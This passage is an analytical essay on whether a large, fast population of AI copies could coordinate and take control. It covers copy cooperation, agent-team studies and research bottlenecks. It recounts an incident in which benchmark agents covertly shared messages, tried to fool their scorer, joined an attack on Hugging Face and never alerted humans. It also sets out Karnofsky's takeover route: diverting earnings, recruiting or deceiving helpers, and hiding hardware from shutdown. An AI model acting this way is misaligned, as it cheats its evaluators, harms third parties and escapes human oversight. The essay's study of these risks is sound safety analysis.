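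Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *p* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational player should reason like this. Causal decision theorists object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting earns more whatever the other does. Evidential decision theorists reply that a player who defects should expect its copy to have defected too. A copy that reasons evidentially can cooperate without caring about the other.

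Randomness weakens the argument. Operators usually add some to a language model's output, so two runs with the same instructions can give different answers. Suppose everyone knows that a model cooperates in 80 per cent of runs, and that the runs are independent. One run's choice then gives no further information about the other's. Defecting scores higher, as it might against a stranger, earning 4.2 points on average compared with 2.4 for cooperating. The argument is also weaker when copies are in different positions. If one copy must fail so that a hundred can succeed, the other copies don't face its choice. They would all have to commit to a rule before any of them knew which copy would have to fail.

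A group with a shared goal avoids these difficulties. If both players care about their combined score, mutual cooperation is worth 6 points, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

A language model that cooperates with everybody will also cooperate with its copies, so a test of loyalty between copies has to compare games between copies with games against a different model. It also matters whether the model knows which opponent it has. Even with these controls, models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, and how they play it for points may not predict well how they act during a long job.

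### What it costs to divide a job

Amdahl's law limits how much extra workers can speed up a job that has a sequential part. Coordinating also adds work that a single copy wouldn't have. A group of *n* copies has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could communicate, so ten copies have 45 and a thousand have 499,500. A hierarchy with one manager for every ten subordinates would connect a thousand workers through 111 managers and only 1,110 links. But a discovery by one worker may have to pass through five managers to reach another, and each manager may shorten it or get it wrong.

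Copies of a language model normally communicate in text. This restricts identical copies less than it seems to, because a copy that reads everything another has read and written can rebuild the other's working memory. But a large group produces too much text to share in full. A hundred copies writing 50 tokens a second each produce 18 million tokens an hour. Even with working memory compressed as in DeepSeek-V3, a copy that kept all of this in its working memory would need more than 1,000 gigabytes for each hour of text, more than a dozen H100s can hold. So the copies have to send summaries, and the copy writing a summary has to guess what the others will need. Engineers may find ways for models to exchange internal states directly, much as Sotala imagined minds exchanging thoughts, but the copies would still have to choose what to attend to.

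Better communication doesn't fix blind spots that all the copies share. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of questions wrong. If five copies made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, and with a thousand copies a majority would almost never be wrong. But if half of the mistakes come from something that every copy misunderstands in the same way, voting can't bring the error rate below 10 per cent. The copies' agreement also makes those shared mistakes look like well-established facts.

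### Controlled studies of agent teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and overall budget, so a team could do better only by using its budget more effectively.

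The researchers tried four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, all the agents discussed the problem with each other. The fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion between agents. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
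|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | about 55% (separate) |
| Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | 34.7% (discussion) | about 21% (separate) |
| Everyday office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (discussion) | about 56% (separate) |
| Jobs at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate) | 27.8% (coordinator) |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | 51.1% (coordinator and discussion) | 44.4% (separate) |
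| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (coordinator and discussion) | 17.0% (separate) |

Working in a team reduced performance by 0.3 per cent on average, but results ranged from an 81 per cent improvement to a 70 per cent decline. The structure of the task explains much of this variation. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company filings and a third could examine the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent.

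Discussion was expensive. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning to finish, a team with a coordinator took 28, and a team that combined a coordinator with discussion took 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these totals, for teams of up to four:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724.

For ten agents it gives 157 turns in total, or about 16 each, compared with 7 for an agent working alone. For a thousand agents it gives about 400 turns each. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and a good hierarchy might avoid the problem, but it is a reason not to assume that output rises in proportion to the number of agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, a weaker Google model did best with seven. A stronger one gained little from having more than five agents when they had a coordinator, and its best group size for open discussion was smaller than the weaker model's.

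Teams helped least where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This was the study's most robust result, and it is a problem for the argument from numbers, which assumes that each copy is good at its work. Factual errors did fall, by 23 per cent on average, in teams where a coordinator or other agents reviewed the work. Mixing different models brought little benefit, though it might be expected to reduce shared blind spots. In a small trial on the website task, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the strong model, and mixed teams that used discussion scored 2 points higher.

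The fixed budget limits what these results imply about takeover. Four agents had to share the roughly 4,800 tokens of reasoning that one agent would have used for each attempt, whereas copies that acquired more hardware would have more computation in total. The study also measured success rather than time. A team that used four times the computation to get the same result in half the time would look inefficient by this measure, but it might win a contest because it was faster.

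*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar optimum for building software. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as it grew further, while the team's total kept rising. The results measure only token use, so they don't show whether larger teams produced better software or finished sooner.

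A commercial project from July 2026 gives a much more favourable impression. One engineer, supervising about 50 automated workflows, ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, which is nearly 49,000 lines a day, or about 970 for each workflow. Porting suits a team of copies unusually well, because the old program already divides the job into parts and shows how each part of the new one should behave. The workflows also had a person in charge. Nobody ran the same project with 10 workflows or with 500, so we don't know at what point adding more would have stopped helping. But the project does show that useful teams can be larger than the small ones that did best in the controlled studies.

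### The Hugging Face incident

The main evidence about cooperation outside experiments comes from an accident. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and return a short code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal system. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

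About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran the same unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was close to a population of copies. These agents were a small share of those launched. METR studied the agents that used the message board, so we can't tell from its figures how many others would have joined if they had found it.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. The cooperation began when an agent with one of these targets posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

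Each agent had instructions only for its own task, so the agents didn't start with a common goal, but those with impossible tasks did have a common obstacle. A general way to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer would have helped all of them, whoever found it, which makes it a public good in Olson's sense. His theory predicts that in a group of several hundred, most members would wait for somebody else to do the work. METR didn't notice this kind of free-riding. Agents preferred work that would help with their own tasks, and a few did nothing else, but most shared their discoveries freely, and some passed on their notes before their runs ended.

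Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks, as members of Shulman's superorganism would. To learn about the scorer, the group needed agents to try experiments that might wreck their own tasks, and long-running agents recruited volunteers with little budget left. One agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds, and the first agent appears to have agreed.

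These volunteers often sacrificed little, however. Many believed they had already ruined their chance of passing by seeing the answer in a forbidden way, and one judged its own prospects "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task seemed too great. The incident is better evidence that copies will help each other when they have little to lose than that they will give up something they value.

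### How the agents organised themselves

The agents were dividing the work among themselves within a day or so. One with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and split the work on deceiving the scorer into several projects. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed on parts of those assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator.

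They also invented rules as they needed them. An agent could claim a piece of shared equipment, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When one agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger for access to some data, another vetoed the request as manipulation, and the first agent complied. When agents began to worry about impersonation, some adopted cryptographic signatures, and 19 posted keys that others could use to check their messages.

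The agents' communication was slow and awkward because the board carried only short messages, and they had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified 5,855 files spread over about a million entries and could decode about three quarters of them. But the agents often understood messages that seemed far too brief to make sense by themselves. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. That fits Sotala's expectation that copies would misunderstand each other less than people do.

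Coordination also broke down regularly. Agents reported duplicated work and said that others ignored their requests to wait. One gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Some predicted waves of computer resets from very little data, and other agents rearranged their work around forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

The agents' most serious mistake was one they shared. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct code for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code and fail them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI's version made no such check, so submitting the code would have earned a perfect score. Hundreds of agents instead spent days trying to defeat the supposed check, and adding more agents to the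 board put more effort into the wrong problem. People who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake, so it isn't clear how much of this came from the agents being copies.

### What the cooperation was for

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the others. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped something useful would turn up. The agents were cheating on a test with more determination than their developer had expected, but this doesn't amount to a plan to take power from people.

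The lack of dissent is more troubling. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined it, although they often recognised that doing so was outside their instructions. One refused because it judged the activity malicious. METR's search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity externally, and none that tried. Several hundred human conspirators would have to worry that one of them would talk. Copies with the same dispositions may all stay silent for the same reason, just as they may all make the same mistake.

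The agents' cooperation to get a passing score doesn't show that copies would cooperate to take control. Every agent could have used the same trick to fool the scorer without taking anything from the others, but copies that seized money or machines would have to decide who got them. The agents also served one developer and had nearly identical instructions. Copies working for rival companies would have more reason to oppose each other.

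Training might explain some of what happened. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated messages from strangers as legitimate instructions. Testing this explanation was outside the scope of METR's investigation. If training is the cause, developers could weaken the tendency, but they have a commercial reason to strengthen it, since customers want agents that work well in teams.

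METR also could not tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. METR believes that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, and some of the experiments needed an agent to report back after its own run had ended. But by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

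The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that these copies made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

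## What faster thinking achieves when the world sets the pace

The agents in the Hugging Face incident could think and write to each other as much as their budgets allowed, but they lacked a fact about the benchmark's scorer that they could learn only by trying things and waiting for the results. The premise that more and faster thinking yields real-world results depends on how often progress requires information that can only be obtained this way.

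### Kelly's case against thinkism

Kelly made his case in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on The Technium, in response to a story told by some believers in a sudden technological leap. In the story, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours and works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It emails orders to laboratories that make proteins for customers. Two days later it has a set of proteins that assembles itself into a tiny machine, which can build more advanced machines.

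Kelly thought a smarter-than-human AI might well exist by 2045, but he expected "not much" to happen the next day. To expect more, he wrote, is to confuse intelligence with work. He argued that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading every scientific paper in the world, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to do more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because researchers have to wait for the cells' metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation of a cell can run as fast as the computer allows, but people still have to check it against real cells, which don't speed up.

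He also had "no doubt" that a very capable AI would accelerate science, but he ruled out a flood of discoveries in the first minute, hour, day or year. That is a good answer to the story about the proteins, but it has little bearing on a population of copies that works for ten years.

Kelly's collider is his most convincing example. A reader who commented on a reply to his essay agreed that accelerators were the best current case of a step that stays slow, since nothing like Moore's law makes them cheaper and better. His example of cells is more mixed. In the years since 2008, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most known proteins by computation, which used to take months of laboratory work for a single protein. AlphaFold replaced a great many experiments, but only after learning from shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring.

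### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a project takes ten years, two of them spent thinking and eight running trials. If thought becomes 100 times faster, the two years shrink to about a week and the project takes 8.02 years. If the faster thinkers also halve the trial time by designing better experiments, it takes 4.02 years. If another ten-year project is 95 per cent thought, the same increase in thinking speed alone cuts it to about seven months.

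| Ten-year project | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 100 times faster | Thought 100 times faster, trial time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years of thought, 8 years of trials | 8.2 years | 8.02 years | 4.02 years |
| 9.5 years of thought, 6 months of trials | 1.45 years | 7 months | 4 months |

This is Amdahl's law again, with trials as the part that doesn't speed up. In the upper row, going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves about two months, while halving the trials saves four years. Progress in a field full of trials therefore depends on whether better thinking reduces the number of trials or the length of each. Showing that biological processes in cells can't be sped up settles only part of the argument in the critics' favor, and pointing to ever faster chips hardly addresses it.

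The sum overstates the time saved by faster thinking in one respect, because it counts thinking and trials as if they never overlapped. Scientists usually think while an experiment runs. If all the thinking in the upper row already happened during the trials, speeding it up would save no time.

A larger population of digital minds could run a hundred such projects at once if it had a hundred laboratories, but each project would still take eight years.

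### The reply to Kelly

*Think Twice* (2013), a long essay answering Kelly, argues that people often have all the pieces of a discovery for centuries without putting them together, and that experiments themselves can go faster.

The historical cases support the first point. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old and were widespread by 1280, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a device of about 30 bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, in around 100 BC. More than 1,400 years passed before anyone made gearing as complex. Indian doctors described inoculation against smallpox long before vaccination arrived in 1796. (The essay puts the delay at 2,550 years, dating the knowledge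 to about 750 BC. It also dates the text to the "8th century", and if that means AD, the delay was about a thousand years.)

These are real delays, and thought could presumably have shortened some of them. But the missing steps look easier than they were to anyone who already knows the answers. Other requirements may also have been missing. *Think Twice* concedes that Greece may have been too small or unstable to keep making complex gears, and that Indian doctors may have needed to know about cells. Edward Jenner's vaccine depended on an observation about the world, that people who had caught cowpox didn't catch smallpox. The list also doesn't show what share of today's unsolved problems are like the balloon rather than the collider.

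The essay also argues that a clever enough mind needs surprisingly little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, which holds about 168 bits of information. But they already knew Napoleon's face, so the picture only had to remind them of it. A scientist facing an unexplained disease has no such memory to draw on.

*Think Twice* cites the Second World War as evidence that research can speed up despite slow experiments. It credits the six years of war with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and roughly estimates that innovation ran at three to four times its earlier rate, a figure it acknowledges is subjective. But radar and the jet engine already worked before the war began. The period does show that money, people and urgency can speed up research considerably. Because much of the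 money went on factories and test sites, though, it is evidence for the value of resources in general, and only partly for the value of thought.

### Faster, smaller, parallel and better chosen

*Think Twice* lists four ways to get more from experiments: do each one faster, make each one more efficient, run many in parallel, or choose the most useful ones. The best evidence is for running them in parallel. Drug researchers already do this with robots, in what is called high-throughput screening. One machine tests 1,536 compounds at once without human help, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, so it could test 100,000 compounds in 66 cycles.

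Parallel tests produce more answers per month, but they don't make a month-long test any shorter. If planning one test requires the result of another, the tests have to run in turn, unless experimenters can try every combination at once. For a treatment that involves three decisions with ten options each, settling the decisions one at a time takes three rounds and 30 tests, while trying all the combinations takes one round and 1,000 tests. With ten decisions, the single round would need ten billion tests. Enough laboratories can therefore save time, but the number of tests rises steeply with each round they skip.

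The case for smaller and faster experiments is mostly conjecture. The essay describes dropping a grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. That would work, because gravity is the same and a shorter fall takes less time, but a cell doesn't divide sooner in a smaller dish. The essay suggests that engineers could build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, but it cites nobody who has done so, and researchers would still have to check the imitation against living cells. The essay also describes a computer on the ocean floor where minds run ten million times faster than ours and simulate most of what they need, which is science fiction so far.

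Choosing better experiments is the most promising of the four for a digital mind, because choosing is thought. *Think Twice* supposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way to examine that guess. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, built a simulated researcher that tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability *β* it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses are any good, its chance of testing a good one is

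*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

When half the hypotheses are good, a brilliant researcher (*β* = 0.9) succeeds 1.7 times as often as an ordinary one (*β* = 0.1). The ratio rises to 4.8 when one in ten is good and 8.3 when one in a hundred is. It can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine, however rare good hypotheses become. For the hundredfold saving in *Think Twice*, the lesser mind would have to pick the best hypothesis on purpose less than one time in a hundred and have almost no chance of finding a good one by luck.

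The speed of discovery also depended on how long each test took. A simulated researcher that always made the best choice needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. But Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance and made it the same for every researcher, so the simulation works out the consequences of Kelly's view without testing it. The simulated researcher also starts with a ready-made list of hypotheses, whereas the obstacle to hot-air balloons was that nobody had thought of them.

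In another version of the simulation, Luuk added ten steps that needed slow permission from somebody, and the brilliant researcher's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 to 2.8 in the setting with quick tests. Like cells, laws, licences and committees run on calendar time. But a copy could get around them by forging a signature or stealing a password, so they are a weaker limit on minds that ignore the rules.

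### When ideas get harder to find

Even if copies could do all the experiments they wanted, they might find less and less. Thorstad makes this case in his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Riley Harris has summarised. He is arguing against runaway self-improvement, which the argument from speed and numbers doesn't depend on, but his reasons for doubt apply to any research that copies might do.

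Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. From 1971 to 2014, engineers kept Moore's law going, doubling the capacity of computer hardware about every two years, but only by using vastly more labour and money. By one leading estimate, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold over the period. Thompson and colleagues, whom Harris cites, also found that exponential growth in hardware gave only linear gains on problems such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. If each doubling of hardware improves a forecast's accuracy by the same amount, a millionfold increase in hardware, or about twenty doublings, improves it by only about twenty times that amount.

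An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years means that it halved about every ten years. Suppose copies did 100 times as much research as people do now, and were slowed only by the same decline in productivity. They would make 43 years' worth of progress in about two and a half years, compared with about five months without the decline. Diminishing returns would remove most of the benefit, but the remaining speedup would still be alarming. With only ten times as much research, the same progress would take about 25 years, which would give other people plenty of time to react. Both estimates assume that designing better chips requires only thought, but testing a new manufacturing process means building it.

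Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If progress needs several components and one is hard to improve, that one limits the pace of the whole. Commenters on Harris's summary objected that the inputs to AI research can replace each other. A laboratory that runs short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for methods that need less. Another commenter asked why bottlenecks hadn't kept computers from beating people at chess and Go. But those games are unusual, because a program that plays against itself gets perfect feedback as fast as its computer can run, with no need for tests in the outside world.

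The main reply to Thorstad comes from economics. One commenter cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who showed in 2023 that growth can keep accelerating even when ideas get much harder to find. This result depends on AI being able to do most economically useful work and on people being able to turn extra output into extra AI workers. Suppose each doubling of technology takes three times as much research as the last. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes three times as long as the last. But if each doubling also lets people run four times as many AI researchers, the next takes only three quarters as long. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. If the number of AI researchers only doubled each time, each doubling of technology would take 50% longer than the last, and progress would slow down.

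The reply is correct about the mathematics, so diminishing returns alone can't settle the matter. But its assumption about work is demanding, because "most economically useful tasks" includes building chip factories and running laboratories, which Kelly said thought couldn't do. The models show what would follow if machines could do this physical work too. Another commenter added that faster economic growth doesn't by itself mean that AI can overpower anyone, which needs a separate argument.

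### Software: more code, fewer extra releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI already writes much of the code and each later stage leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure of output grew after developers had adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

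| Stage of production | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The usual comparison, 180 per cent more commits but 30 per cent more releases, slightly overstates the gap. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, since these can't release software directly. The gap is still large for the two earlier generations of tools alone, with commits up 140 per cent and releases up about 30 per cent.

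Demirer and colleagues explain it by the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what is ready. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. To see what this implies, give the two equal weight, start both at 1, and let AI's output grow to *x* while human effort *h* stays the same:

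finished work = ((*x*⁻³ + *h*⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling *x* raises finished work by 21 per cent. Raising *x* tenfold increases it by 26 per cent, and raising *x* any further adds nothing more. Doubling both *x* and *h* doubles finished work.

The study isn't an experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period. The researchers tried to rule this out by matching developers on earlier activity and by running the same analysis on tools that don't use AI. They also looked at four large app marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had multiplied in three of them and changed little in the fourth. People's total use of new apps during the apps' first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either many of the new apps were poor or people take time to find good ones, but the data can't show which.

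A hostile population wouldn't need customers, so the figures on app use matter little here. It also wouldn't have to wait for human reviewers, because copies could review each other's work, which amounts to raising *h* along with *x*. It would then depend on how well the copies review, and copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. The study is therefore strong evidence about companies in which people check what AI writes, but weaker evidence about a group with no human reviewers. It does show that such a group would have to be as good at checking, testing and repairing code as at writing it.

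### AI research and the computing it needs

Although AI research happens on computers, researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes computing power and time. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that this requirement, not a shortage of researchers, holds AI companies back. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times as much computing power.

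Copies of an AI researcher need the same chips as the experiments. If the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best people, Inference Magazine says, a company should use all of those chips for experiments. The Gemini researcher guessed that ten times the computing gives five times the progress. At that rate, halving the computing would leave roughly 62 per cent of the progress. A company that moved half of its experimental computing to running copies would need them to make each remaining experiment about 1.6 times as productive before it gained anything. Copies that are good at choosing experiments might manage that.

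The article also guesses that companies spend about 60 per cent of their computing on customers, 30 per cent on training the next model and 10 per cent on experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which nearly reverses the split between training and experiments. Experiments would then have far more computing to begin with, so a company could more easily spare some for copies. The estimate also suggests that AI research involves a lot of experiments, as Inference Magazine says.

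Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI research would keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks. Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and this makes research 15 per cent more productive. On past trends, that increase makes training about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly one more point. Each gain is then enough to produce another of about the same size. Below 15 per cent, each gain is smaller than the one before it, and the process gradually stops.

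To estimate the real figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point. On the same arithmetic, staff would have had to become about ten times as productive to reach the threshold. The fourfold figure is itself "very likely to be an overestimate", since it comes from what people said about their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers produced answers between 1.4 and 2 times, which would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

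Even 9 per cent isn't negligible. A one-point improvement would lead to another 0.56 of a point, then 0.32, and so on, adding up to about 2.3 points. Research would go faster than it would without AI but would still need new chips and people to keep it moving. The figure may also be rising. In tests of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did as well as human researchers half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company is short of chips, so it presumably thought the coding was worth the experiments it gave up.

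The companies' own output figures call for the same caution as those from GitHub. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code grew more than any other measure in Demirer's data, and releases grew least.

An acceleration might also stop soon after it began. If two steps each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only halves the total. If the software that drives a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, perfect software can at most double the speed. Some improvements in method help only with larger training runs, so they are of little use until somebody has built the machines. Nobody yet knows whether clever labour can replace the computing used for experiments, and the one attempt to measure this that Cunningham and colleagues describe was inconclusive. In the United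 States, local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### From proofs to laboratories

Mathematics comes closest to the opposite of Kelly's case. A proof needs no laboratory, and if it is written in a formal language, a computer can check each step. A mathematical project can therefore be 95 per cent thought, like the project described earlier, or even more. But if the proof is in ordinary prose, a human expert has to read it, which can take months. Producing a million such proofs would add little to mathematics if no one read them, just as the unused apps add little to software.

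Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed ahead in fields where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, games and software development, before it does so in messier ones. Breaking into computers is somewhat similar, since a failed attempt takes little time. A population of copies could become formidable at such work while remaining no faster than people at, say, growing crops or curing a disease. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that progress might spill over into other fields. A system built only to do well on benchmarks could discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would be useful everywhere.

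Predictions differ most about biology. In a passage that Inference Magazine quotes, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. For research to go ten times faster, unavoidable waits could take up no more than a tenth of the present total time, even if all the thinking took no time. In the project with eight years of trials, copies would have to cut those trials to less than a year. Screening robots and better-chosen experiments might achieve that for finding which compound binds to a protein, but it is much harder to see how they could for testing whether a treatment keeps people healthy for five years. Inference Magazine expects the supply of experiments to be the main limit in biomedical research, robotics and chip design.

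Once invented, a new technology takes time to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920. Factory owners had to be willing to replace their equipment, and somebody had to make the replacements. Digital minds that controlled the factories wouldn't have to persuade the owners, but they would still need steel, motors, and people or machines to install the new equipment.

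Kelly, however, was writing about immortality, fusion and self-building machines, which may well take decades of trials. He doesn't claim in the essay that a takeover has to wait for a discovery. Someone who wants to deceive an official, buy a company or use an existing weapon has far less to find out.

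## Whether a large, fast population could take control

A population of digital minds that met the first four premises would still start out owning nothing. A company would own its machines and earnings, and the company's staff could read its records and stop its programs. To take control, the digital minds would have to acquire things that people now own and keep them after people noticed.

### Karnofsky's route to control

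In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky described one way this could happen. The copies earn money through research or trading and spend it on hardware to run more copies. They recruit people, some with honest promises of good treatment later and others by deception or threats. With these allies, or by hiding their activity on their operator's own servers, they secure machines that nobody else can switch off. From such a "headquarters" they build or take over enough military equipment to overpower everyone else.

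He supports some of these steps much better than others. He calculates the number of copies from estimates of what they would cost to train and run. For income, he compares the copies with highly paid professionals. He admits it's hard to say how fast they could make money, though he thinks they might well gather huge resources quickly. He details the remaining steps (allies, safe hardware and physical force) in an appendix he calls "necessarily speculative". He offers these details as examples and doesn't want his conclusion to depend on any one of them.

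That is reasonable up to a point, since copies that failed with one method could try another. But almost every route includes hardware that people can't shut down. If people could reliably find and close the sites that house it, they would block most of the routes at once.

Digital minds also could not simply spend their earnings on hardware, because the money would go to whoever operates them. Ten million copies earning $50,000 a year each would bring in $500 billion. If they secretly diverted 1 per cent of it, they would have $5 billion a year, a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. That would buy a lot of chips, but auditors look for losses of this kind.

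Karnofsky considers two ways a takeover could begin. In one, companies run huge numbers of copies because it is profitable, and let them operate vehicles, factories and perhaps military drones. Apart from scattered incidents, the copies behave well until they have a good chance of winning together. In the other, people restrict AI to a small part of the world's computers, which leaves many others that an escaped copy could run on. Chips have become scarce since he wrote, so an escaped copy would now have to outbid paying customers or use their machines unnoticed.

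### Bodies, switches and warnings

Karnofsky answers the objection that digital minds have no bodies by arguing that they could get people to act for them and could operate robots from a distance. Presidents and gang leaders also get most of their physical work done by giving orders. However, human helpers may reveal the plan. If each helper independently has a 1 per cent chance of going to the authorities, the chance that none of them does is about 60 per cent with fifty helpers, but less than 1 per cent with five hundred. Helpers who don't know whom they are working for can't betray the plan, although they may notice something odd.

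The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI could talk many people into helping. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They discount experiments in which subjects only state a belief or give a small bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. By that standard, even an AI that raised far more money than human canvassers wouldn't refute their prediction. But Karnofsky's route may need little persuasion of this kind, because many of the helpers could be working for pay.

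People could also turn off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he expects a large population to find ways to protect itself. A site that officially belonged to a human ally might go unnoticed, and copies that controlled weapons might deter an attack, as some small countries do. He also suggests that a huge population could hide in a relatively small space, perhaps underground.

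On present hardware, a population of digital minds that rivals humanity would have to run mostly in data centres that people know about. At the rate estimated for GPT-5, 300 million workers would need about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A site with 10,000 chips would draw only 11 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre, but it would run just 150,000 workers. Deciding to switch off the known data centres would be difficult if hospitals and banks depended on the same machines.

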